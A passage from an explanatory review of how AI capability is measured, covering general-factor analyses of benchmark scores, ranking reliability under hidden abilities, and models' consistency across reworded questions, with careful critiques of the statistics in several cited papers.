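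Epoch AI uses this component to compare two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve them all. Both worlds produce similar tables of scores. Claude's pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

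One extension of the ECI gives each model four abilities instead of one and places groups of people on the same scales. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual and abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can represent this pattern, because it would have to rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other.

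The four abilities are roughly abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and the skills measured by older question-answering tests. The extended version predicts held-out scores much better than one ability does, though some of that gain may come from including human test-takers. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have scores. Without extra assumptions, such as that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The data therefore suggest more than one dimension, but they don't establish which ones.

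Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it explained 77%. Krakauer concludes that the models had become more specialised, and says that improvement over time can't explain the fall because there is almost no time trend within a six-month period. However, the earlier period lasted 13 months, so a trend within it could have raised the 92% figure.

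Seven models are also too few to measure such a change well. The two shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks, the 95% intervals with seven models are 0.46 to 0.99 and −0.09 to 0.95. Averaging over ten pairs helps only a little, because they all come from the same models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink, which can lower correlations even if no model has specialised.

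From September 2024 onwards, Krakauer had only four models with results on four benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell to 64% and a second component appeared to grow, but four models are too few for parallel analysis. No second component passed that test in any analysis where Krakauer used it.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found an average correlation of −0.24 between the residual benchmark scores. Krakauer interprets this as evidence that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, but removing the component would produce about this value even without such a trade-off. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five residuals must then add up to almost zero, and if the residuals vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their average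 correlation has to be close to −1/4.

After adjusting for date, but without removing the first component, Krakauer found a correlation of 0.90 between school mathematics and writing code, and 0.86 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science. School mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at only 0.47. The benchmarks seem to form two groups, although 19 models are too few to establish this firmly.

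Adding DeepSeek V3 to the data changed the direction of the first component's weights by 6.4 degrees, where 0 would mean identical weights and 90 no relation between them. Krakauer calls this "the Great Rotation" and considers it the paper's most consequential result. The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new indices would give models almost identical scores.

### A structural test and a predictive test

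Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks done with software tools, measure something that a general score does not. Four of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks were economic. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, then ran two tests, which gave different results.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four economic benchmarks form their own factor after adjustment for release date. They didn't, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together on one, but the factors were strongly correlated and the estimates were imprecise.

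In the predictive test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the held-out scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and it stayed almost the same when Zhu counted each of the 89 base models only once.

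The two results are compatible because a second dimension can be too weak to stand out from random data in a table of 96 rows and still slightly improve predictions. Zhu therefore recommends that benchmark designers run both tests and state which one supports the claim that their benchmark measures something new.

The predictive result holds for linear methods, which fitted best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the extra information isn't specifically economic. Each time one economic benchmark was held out, the other three stayed in the data, so the factors may have picked up similarities among the four. Zhu points out that holding out all four at once would be a stricter test.

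One of Zhu's baselines, the first factor alone, explained surprisingly little of the variance in held-out scores (11%), although it accounted for most of the common variance. This is probably because Zhu rotated the three factors to make them easier to interpret, which can split a general ability among them. The first factor is then not the general factor, and the plain average is a much better measure of general ability.

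A general score would give someone choosing a model a good first guess at how it performs on an economic benchmark. But it would leave over a fifth of the variance unexplained, which can easily be enough to change the order of similar models.

### Abilities that the benchmarks don't cover

Both of Zhu's tests use only the benchmarks on the leaderboard, so they can't reveal an ability that none of those benchmarks measures. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from neuropsychology: completing abstract patterns, finding tokens hidden in boxes, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Many models did well on text versions of the tests but much worse on image versions. On one version of the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. The researchers conclude that their tests correlate with general capability but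 also measure distinct abilities. However, they tested only ten models, which is few for separating abilities statistically.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, proposes a mathematical theory of how much benchmarks miss. It borrows from stereology, the study of how to infer the shape of a solid object from slices or projections. Each model has an ability profile with $D$ dimensions, but the benchmarks measure only $d$ of them. The theory estimates $d$ from the variances of the principal components, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$:

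$$d = \frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_k^2}$$

In the time-trend example, one component has a variance of 8.2 and the other nine have 0.2 each, which gives $d = 1.48$. Among models from the same date, $d$ is 10. This measure depends mostly on the largest components. The rule used earlier for trajectories, which counts the directions needed to reach 95% of the variance, would give eight dimensions instead of 1.48.

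Wang found a $d$ of 2.11 for 295 models on 12 benchmarks. It rose to 4.80 among the better half of those models, and two other leaderboards showed similar increases. Selecting models by their average score narrows the range of general ability, so some increase is expected even if the abilities haven't changed. The higher value is still the relevant one for people considering only the better models.

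Wang then estimates how often the top model on a leaderboard isn't really the best. The calculation assumes that the $D$ abilities are independent and that each follows the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The observed part of a model's quality is the sum of the squares of its $d$ measured abilities, and the hidden part is the sum of the squares of the rest. True quality is the total of the two. Wang gives this bound for $n$ models:

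$$P(\text{the top model isn't the best}) \le \Phi\left(-\frac{L_1}{s}\right)+\dots+\Phi\left(-\frac{L_{n-1}}{s}\right), \qquad s = 2\sqrt{2(D-d)}$$

Here $L_j$ is the top model's lead over rival $j$ in observed quality, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. An error is less likely when the lead is larger and more likely when there are more hidden abilities.

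The hidden part of each model's quality has a variance of $2(D-d)$, so the difference between two models' hidden parts has a variance of $4(D-d)$ and a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{D-d}$. If there are 16 hidden abilities and a model leads one rival by 4, the chance that the rival is really better is $\Phi(-4/8)$, or 31%. Wang's appendix uses this version for a single pair, but the main formula has an extra $\sqrt{2}$ in the denominator, which raises the figure to 36%. The main formula is still a valid upper bound, but it is looser than necessary.

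Summing the bound over several rivals makes it much weaker. With ten rivals that are each 4 behind, it comes to 3.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The probabilities for single pairs are more useful. Wang estimates that the top two of the better models on the 12 benchmarks would swap places between 38% and 49% of the time if we could measure everything. Their scores are so close that we'd expect a result near 50% under almost any assumption about hidden abilities.

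The assumptions matter more when the lead is larger. One problem is that squaring the abilities makes an ability of −2 add as much to quality as +2. A model far below average on everything would count as excellent, although it would rank near the bottom of any leaderboard. Replacing the sum of squares with a plain sum would fix this, but hidden abilities could still reverse the ranking.

Independence is harder to defend, since the general factor is evidence that abilities usually rise and fall together. If this is also true of the hidden abilities, a model that leads on the benchmarks probably leads on some hidden abilities too. In the example with a lead of 4, if the top model is also ahead by 4 on average in the hidden part, with the same spread around that average, the chance that the rival is better falls from 31% to 16%. Wang describes the independent case as optimistic because relationships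 among the hidden abilities would make rankings less reliable. But that comparison still assumes that the hidden abilities are unrelated to the measured ones, whereas a general factor makes it most likely that the two rise and fall together.

The number of hidden abilities, $D$, is also very uncertain. Wang's three methods put it between 6 and 184. Under the theory, the correlation between observed and true quality is $\sqrt{d/D}$, so with $d$ at 4.80 it could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.89.

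Wang also reports a geometric "blind spot" that is 26 to 385 times the gap between the top two models, depending on the leaderboard. The blind spot is an upper bound on how far apart two profiles could be while producing the same scores. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, this bound is 21.2 units, but the theory places all the profiles inside a ball with a radius of 5.05, so no two can be more than 10.1 apart. The bounds for the other two leaderboards also exceed the largest possible distance, so we can't use these ratios to judge how much the benchmarks miss.

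A simpler experiment gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on bell curves or independence. Wang split the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times, and compared how the two sets ranked the better models. The top model differed in 92% of the splits, and on average nearly three of the top five changed. This probably overstates how unreliable the full set is, because six benchmarks give a noisier ranking than twelve and close scores at the top are easy to reorder. Still, it shows that a strong general factor doesn't guarantee agreement about which model is best.

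### Why this doesn't carry over to geometric properties

A general factor summarises the correlations between the columns of a table. In these studies, the columns are test scores, and none of them measures displacement, curvature or invariance. Even if each of these geometric properties were related to the general factor, they might not be closely related to each other. For example, if displacement and smoothness (curvature with the scale reversed) each had a correlation of 0.5 with the factor, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

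The two kinds of study also tend to compare different things. Benchmark factors describe differences between models, while Jiang and colleagues used displacement and curvature to separate correct from incorrect traces by the same model. A relationship found in one kind of comparison can disappear or reverse in the other. Two models could have the same general ability even if one reaches its answers directly and the other changes course many times.

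When benchmarks rank models in much the same order, a score that matches one of them will usually match the rest. Ma and colleagues compute a health score from hidden states, and its rank correlations with several benchmarks are all above 0.9. Because the benchmarks largely agree with each other, these correlations should not be counted as independent confirmations of the score.

To find out whether geometric properties share a general factor, researchers would have to measure them on many models with the same method and the same problems. They would also have to put displacement on a common scale and adjust for trace length, model size and release date before computing the correlations.

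## What a profile shows that aggregate accuracy does not

Most benchmarks use a single wording for each question and report the share that a model gets right. Even a general factor computed from many such scores can't show whether a model would have kept its answer if the question had been worded differently, or whether its reasoning was focused or scattered. Some researchers have measured these properties directly, so we can check how much of this information was already in the accuracy figures.

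### Two wordings of the same question

Suppose that we ask a model a set of yes/no questions, each in two wordings with the same correct answer. Let $R$ be the share of questions it gets right in both wordings, $D$ the share it gets wrong in both, and $U$ the share it gets right in exactly one. A question in the first group adds two right answers out of two, a question in the second adds none, and a question in the third adds one. Accuracy over both wordings, $A$, and agreement between the two answers, $I$, are therefore

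$$A = R + \frac{U}{2}, \qquad I = R + D, \qquad R + D + U = 1$$

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses this identity to distinguish models with the same accuracy. Models with $(R, D, U) = (0.8, 0.2, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 0.4)$ are both 80% accurate, but the first gives the same answer to both wordings every time, while the second does so only 60% of the time.

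These two models are the extreme cases. If accuracy is 80% on each wording, the share of questions a model gets right in both can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The range shrinks as accuracy rises, to 90% to 95% when accuracy is 95% on each wording, and 98% to 99% when it is 99%, so this part of a profile adds little for a model that is nearly perfect on both.

### A line of people

Jiang and Zhai applied the identity to a simple task. Each prompt describes a line of people through comparisons between neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in shuffled order, and ends with a question about whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version rewrites some comparisons in the form "Bob is behind Amy" and reshuffles them all. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts for each length.

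With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original prompts correctly, but it got both versions right only 56.8% of the time. Its accuracy on the second version was about 69%, so it would have got both right about 53% of the time if success on the two were unrelated. At this length, knowing that the model got one version right therefore does little to help predict whether it will get the other right.

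Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Across all lengths, GPT-5-mini got only the original version right in 278 pairs and only the second version right in 314, together about a third of the total. Its accuracy was still 70% on the original and 72% on the second, which makes it look insensitive to wording.

Some of this disagreement may come from random sampling, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Jiang and Zhai ran a control that only reshuffled the names and comparisons, and it was subject to the same randomness. Rewording every comparison as well lowered agreement by a further 12.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 9.7 for GPT-5, so wording has an effect of its own.

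The task requires less reasoning than the length of the lines suggests, because the person at the front appears in only one comparison and a model can answer by finding that comparison. Because of this shortcut, which Jiang and Zhai acknowledge, their results are better evidence about how models handle wording and long prompts than about how they handle long chains of inference.

Ranking the six models in the main comparison by the share of questions they answered correctly in both versions gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy over the two. But when the prompts used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, which moved it from second place to fourth. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "no" was correct for half of the questions.

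High agreement isn't always a good sign either. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4 on lines of 2,048 people with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, second version | Agreement | Right in both | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 50% | 33% |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63% | 4% |

The last two columns follow from the identity. With low effort, the model agreed with itself more often, but largely because it gave the same wrong answer to both versions. Anyone who treats higher agreement as better would count this as an advantage.

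### One geometry problem in three forms

*Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* extends the comparison to three versions with a framework called GeoRepEval. It takes 158 problems from Indian school textbooks and states each in Euclidean, coordinate and vector form. A problem about the area of a triangle, for instance, can give the lengths of its sides, the coordinates of its corners, or the vectors between them. The main measure, Invariance@3, is the share of the $N$ problems that a model solves in all three forms:

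$$\text{Invariance@3} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{\text{Euclidean}}\; c_i^{\text{coordinate}}\; c_i^{\text{vector}}$$

Each $c_i$ is 1 if the model answers problem $i$ correctly in that form and 0 otherwise, so a single failure makes the product 0. Invariance@3 therefore can't exceed the model's accuracy on its worst form.

Across 11 models, Invariance@3 ranged from 4.4% for Llama 3.1 8B to 66.5% for GPT-OSS 20B. The largest gap between forms was 14 percentage points, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison is most informative for four models that all average about 53% over the three forms:

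| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | All three forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 53% | 46% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 56% | 45% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 54% | 49% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 56% | 50% | 46.8% |

A benchmark that used only the Euclidean form would put Claude Haiku first among these four and GPT-5.1 last. On Invariance@3, GPT-5.1 comes first and Claude Haiku third. The differences are small, since GPT-5.1 solved only 12 more problems in all three forms than Gemini did.

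Average accuracy over the three forms ranks the 11 models in the same order as Invariance@3, except that it barely separates these four. Most of the extra information about ranking therefore comes from testing all three forms rather than from the formula that combines the results.

To find out why models fail on some forms, the researchers also told six models to rewrite coordinate and vector problems in Euclidean form before solving them. Gemini's accuracy on vector problems rose from 45% to 97%, and the researchers conclude that the failures were due to the form of the problem rather than a lack of ability.

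This is only partly convincing, because Gemini's accuracy also rose from 58% to 95% on Euclidean problems, which needed no conversion. Something else about the new procedure must have helped, perhaps the second call to the model. The vector problems gained 15 points more than the Euclidean ones, and this difference is a better guide to the effect of form than the vector problems' full gain of 52 points. Even this comparison is rough, because Euclidean accuracy had little room to rise above 95%.

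The researchers also conclude that weak models don't benefit, but they base this on Llama 3.1 8B alone. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is no larger, gained 55 points on vector problems and 45 on Euclidean ones.

The paper's second measure, the share of problems for which a model gives the same answer in all three forms, also has a flaw. This share can't be lower than Invariance@3, because three correct answers to one problem must be the same. Yet in the conversion experiment it is lower for five of the six models, including Gemini, at 81.2% against 94.8%. The graders probably accepted both 3/2 and 1.5 as correct while the comparison between answers counted them as different, in which case those figures partly reflect differences in notation.

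### How far accuracy predicts invariance

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually be more consistent too, so we need to know whether measuring invariance adds anything beyond accuracy. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested this with theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. Nine models judged whether statements were true or false, first in their original wording and then in several others. For example, "√x is at least 0" can become "0 is at most √x". The main comparison used 50 theorems.

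DeepSeek V3 answered 96.4% of the questions correctly and got every version right for 82% of the theorems. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these figures were 86.0% and 50%. The models therefore differed by about 10 points in accuracy but 32 points in consistency.

Most of this increase follows from arithmetic. If a model has a chance $p$ of answering each version correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all $k$ versions right with probability $p^k$. With six versions, a model with 96.4% accuracy gets them all right 80% of the time, and a model with 86% accuracy does so 40% of the time, a gap of 40 points. Thomas and Thomas confirmed this by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among all its questions, which produced a gap of 40.3 points between models. The real gap was smaller because a model's errors tended to fall on the same theorems.

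Accuracy also ranks the models in much the same order as consistency does. The figures listed for the nine models give a rank correlation of about 0.81. (The paper prints −0.917, which has the wrong sign for its own table.)

To remove the effect of difficulty, Thomas and Thomas then counted only theorems that a model had judged correctly in the original wording. Their conditional inconsistency rate is the share of these theorems for which at least one rewording makes the model answer wrongly. All nine models were right about the original wording of 43 theorems. On these, rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer for 4.7% and Claude Haiku's for 41.9%, although the two models had identical accuracy on the original wordings.

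This measure isn't quite immune to the arithmetic objection, although Thomas and Thomas say it is. A theorem counts as inconsistent if any one of about six rewordings fails, so small error rates still add up. If the failures were independent, Claude Haiku would need to fail only about 9% of rewordings to reach 41.9% inconsistency, and DeepSeek about 1% to reach 4.7%. The difference between the models is large, but an accuracy score averaged over the rewordings would also show it.

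The result doesn't seem to be random variation between attempts. When Thomas and Thomas asked Claude Haiku each question eight times, 35.4% of the theorems it knew had a rewording that it failed in at least three quarters of its attempts. DeepSeek's figure was 4.0%. Most of the other models fell between 8% and 11%, too close together to rank. Claude Haiku was also well above DeepSeek on a larger set of 103 theorems, at 41.7% against 9.5%. This set includes the original 50 theorems, so it isn't a separate replication, although the paper describes it as independent.

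Across the nine models, the conditional rate has a rank correlation of −0.57 with accuracy on the original wordings, so more accurate models tended to change their answers less. With so few models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. One model is much less consistent than the rest, but the data don't establish how well accuracy predicts consistency in general.

Errors in the rewordings can also make a model look inconsistent. Thomas and Thomas checked 15 rewordings that changed a logical connective and found that seven were wrong. Some had turned a one-way statement into a false "if and only if" statement, so a model that rejected it was right. They found such errors by looking for rewordings that at least six of the nine models failed after passing the original.

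They applied a similar check to MathCheck, an existing benchmark, and flagged faulty rewordings in four of its 129 groups of questions. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second to last among the four models they used. The check is useful, but someone still has to read each flagged item, because a rewording that most models fail could also expose a weakness the models share.

### Two correct solutions to one puzzle

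Accuracy can also hide differences in how a model reaches a right answer. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) studies this with logic puzzles on a grid. In one, Tents, the solver places tents next to trees so that each row and column has the required number and no two tents touch.

Each trace becomes a graph in three steps. A program and a language model first divide the text into small claims, such as "the cell in row 3, column 1 has a tent". A second model then looks for the earlier claims that each claim follows from, and draws arrows from those to the later claim. Finally, the puzzle software checks whether each claim is true, where possible.

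Their measure, $\eta$, is based on how weight would flow through this graph. Each claim that doesn't depend on an earlier one starts with an equal share of the weight, which moves along the arrows and splits equally wherever they branch. Adding up the weight that passes through each claim and dividing by the total gives a share $q_v$ for each claim $v$. The measure is then

$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}, \qquad H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

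where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph and $|C^*|$ is the smallest number needed to state the solution. If the weight is spread evenly over all the claims, $\eta$ is 0. If it is as concentrated as it would be on $|C^*|$ equally weighted claims, $\eta$ is 1.

Berdoz and colleagues illustrate the measure with two traces by Qwen3 235B on the same Tents puzzle. Both reach the correct solution, so they score the same on accuracy, but the first has an $\eta$ of 0.059 and the second 0.362. If each trace contained 200 claims and the solution needed 10, the weight would be spread as widely as if it were divided equally among about 168 claims in the first trace and 68 in the second.

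$\eta$ measures how concentrated the reasoning is, but not whether it concentrates on the right claims. Moving all the weight from useful claims to an equal number of irrelevant ones would leave $\eta$ unchanged. The researchers reduce this problem by calculating $\eta$ mainly for solved puzzles. It tends to be higher when a larger part of the graph supports the solution (a correlation of 0.55).

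They also argue that $\eta$ tracks quality better than simpler measures because it is the only measure they tested that correlates positively with the share of claims that are true. Its correlation is 0.37, compared with −0.67 for the number of claims and −0.58 for the number of tokens. But a negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one of the same size, so the simpler measures are stronger predictors. The better argument for $\eta$ is that it is nearly unrelated to the number of tokens, whereas the simpler measures probably reflect how hard the puzzle is.

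Building the graph introduces some error. When the researchers checked 200 of the inferred steps by hand, 75.5% were completely correct, although they counted a step as wrong if even one premise was missing. Using a different language model to extract the claims changed $\eta$ by only 1.9%, which is small compared with the difference between the two traces. But we can't tell from one illustrative pair how often correct traces differ this much.

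### Ten abilities, with and without a total

A profile can also describe broad abilities instead of behaviour on one task. *A Definition of AGI* divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains, based on a widely used theory of human intelligence. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and the total is their sum:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
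| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These results date from October 2025, so they don't describe newer models. The totals give a quick measure of progress between two generations, but they don't show that the whole 30-point gain came from seven domains, while speed and the two kinds of long-term memory didn't improve. The lowest domain score wouldn't be a good summary either, since it is 0 for both models and would show no progress.

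The paper itself warns that the total can mislead. In its example, a system scores 90% overall but cannot store long-term memories. Perfect scores in the other nine domains hide a severe form of amnesia. Another system could reach the same total with 9 points in every domain. The paper therefore recommends publishing the profile with the total, and says other weights could also be reasonable.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a profile with no total score. Their ten faculties include some that the other framework doesn't list separately, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's ability to monitor its own thinking. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, a chart would show what percentage of the adults the system outperforms. They illustrate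 the profile only with invented systems, so there are no results to compare with the 57% for GPT-5.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats on memory may not be the people it beats on reasoning. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would match or beat only about one person in 1,024 on all ten. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the real figure would be higher, but still below half.

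### When only the answer matters

Many people who use a model need correct answers and don't care how it reasons. If each question is asked once, in wording like the test's, the models with $(R, D, U)$ of $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 0.4)$ will both be right 80% of the time, so learning their profiles shouldn't change anyone's choice between them.

The choice of model can change if the questions will come in a different form from the test. Someone who tested only Euclidean problems would choose Claude Haiku over GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 is slightly better on vector problems. The choice can also change if equivalent questions must get the same treatment, as when two customers describe the same case in different words. The first model is then better, because it is right about both customers in 80% of cases, while the second is right about both in 60%.

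The second model is better if we can ask every question twice and send disagreements to a person. It gives the same answer both times on 60% of the questions, and those answers are all correct. The first model always gives the same answer twice, so repeating a question doesn't reveal its errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a correct answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4. Accepting every answer from the first model then gains nothing on average. Accepting only the second model's consistent answers gains 0.6 per question, before accounting for the work of checking the other 40%.

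The method can still help with real models, though their results are less clear-cut. In Jiang and Zhai's task, GPT-5-mini was right about 71% of the time overall and about 81% of the time when its two answers agreed. A user would have to decide whether that improvement justifies asking every question twice and checking a third of them.

It is harder to see how $\eta$ would change a user's decision. If two traces are both correct, a higher value doesn't make the answer more correct, and because $\eta$ is nearly unrelated to token count, it doesn't show which trace used fewer tokens either. $\eta$ could be more useful to developers. Berdoz and colleagues suggest rewarding focused reasoning during training, but they haven't tested this.

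Profiles of broad abilities are also an uncertain guide to practical work. A system that can't store long-term memories is a poor choice for a job that depends on them, whatever its total score. But Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how each faculty affects real-world performance, and they advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual work. A company that can run such a test, with the range of wordings its customers use, will learn more from it than from either framework. If the system fails, the profile may help explain why.
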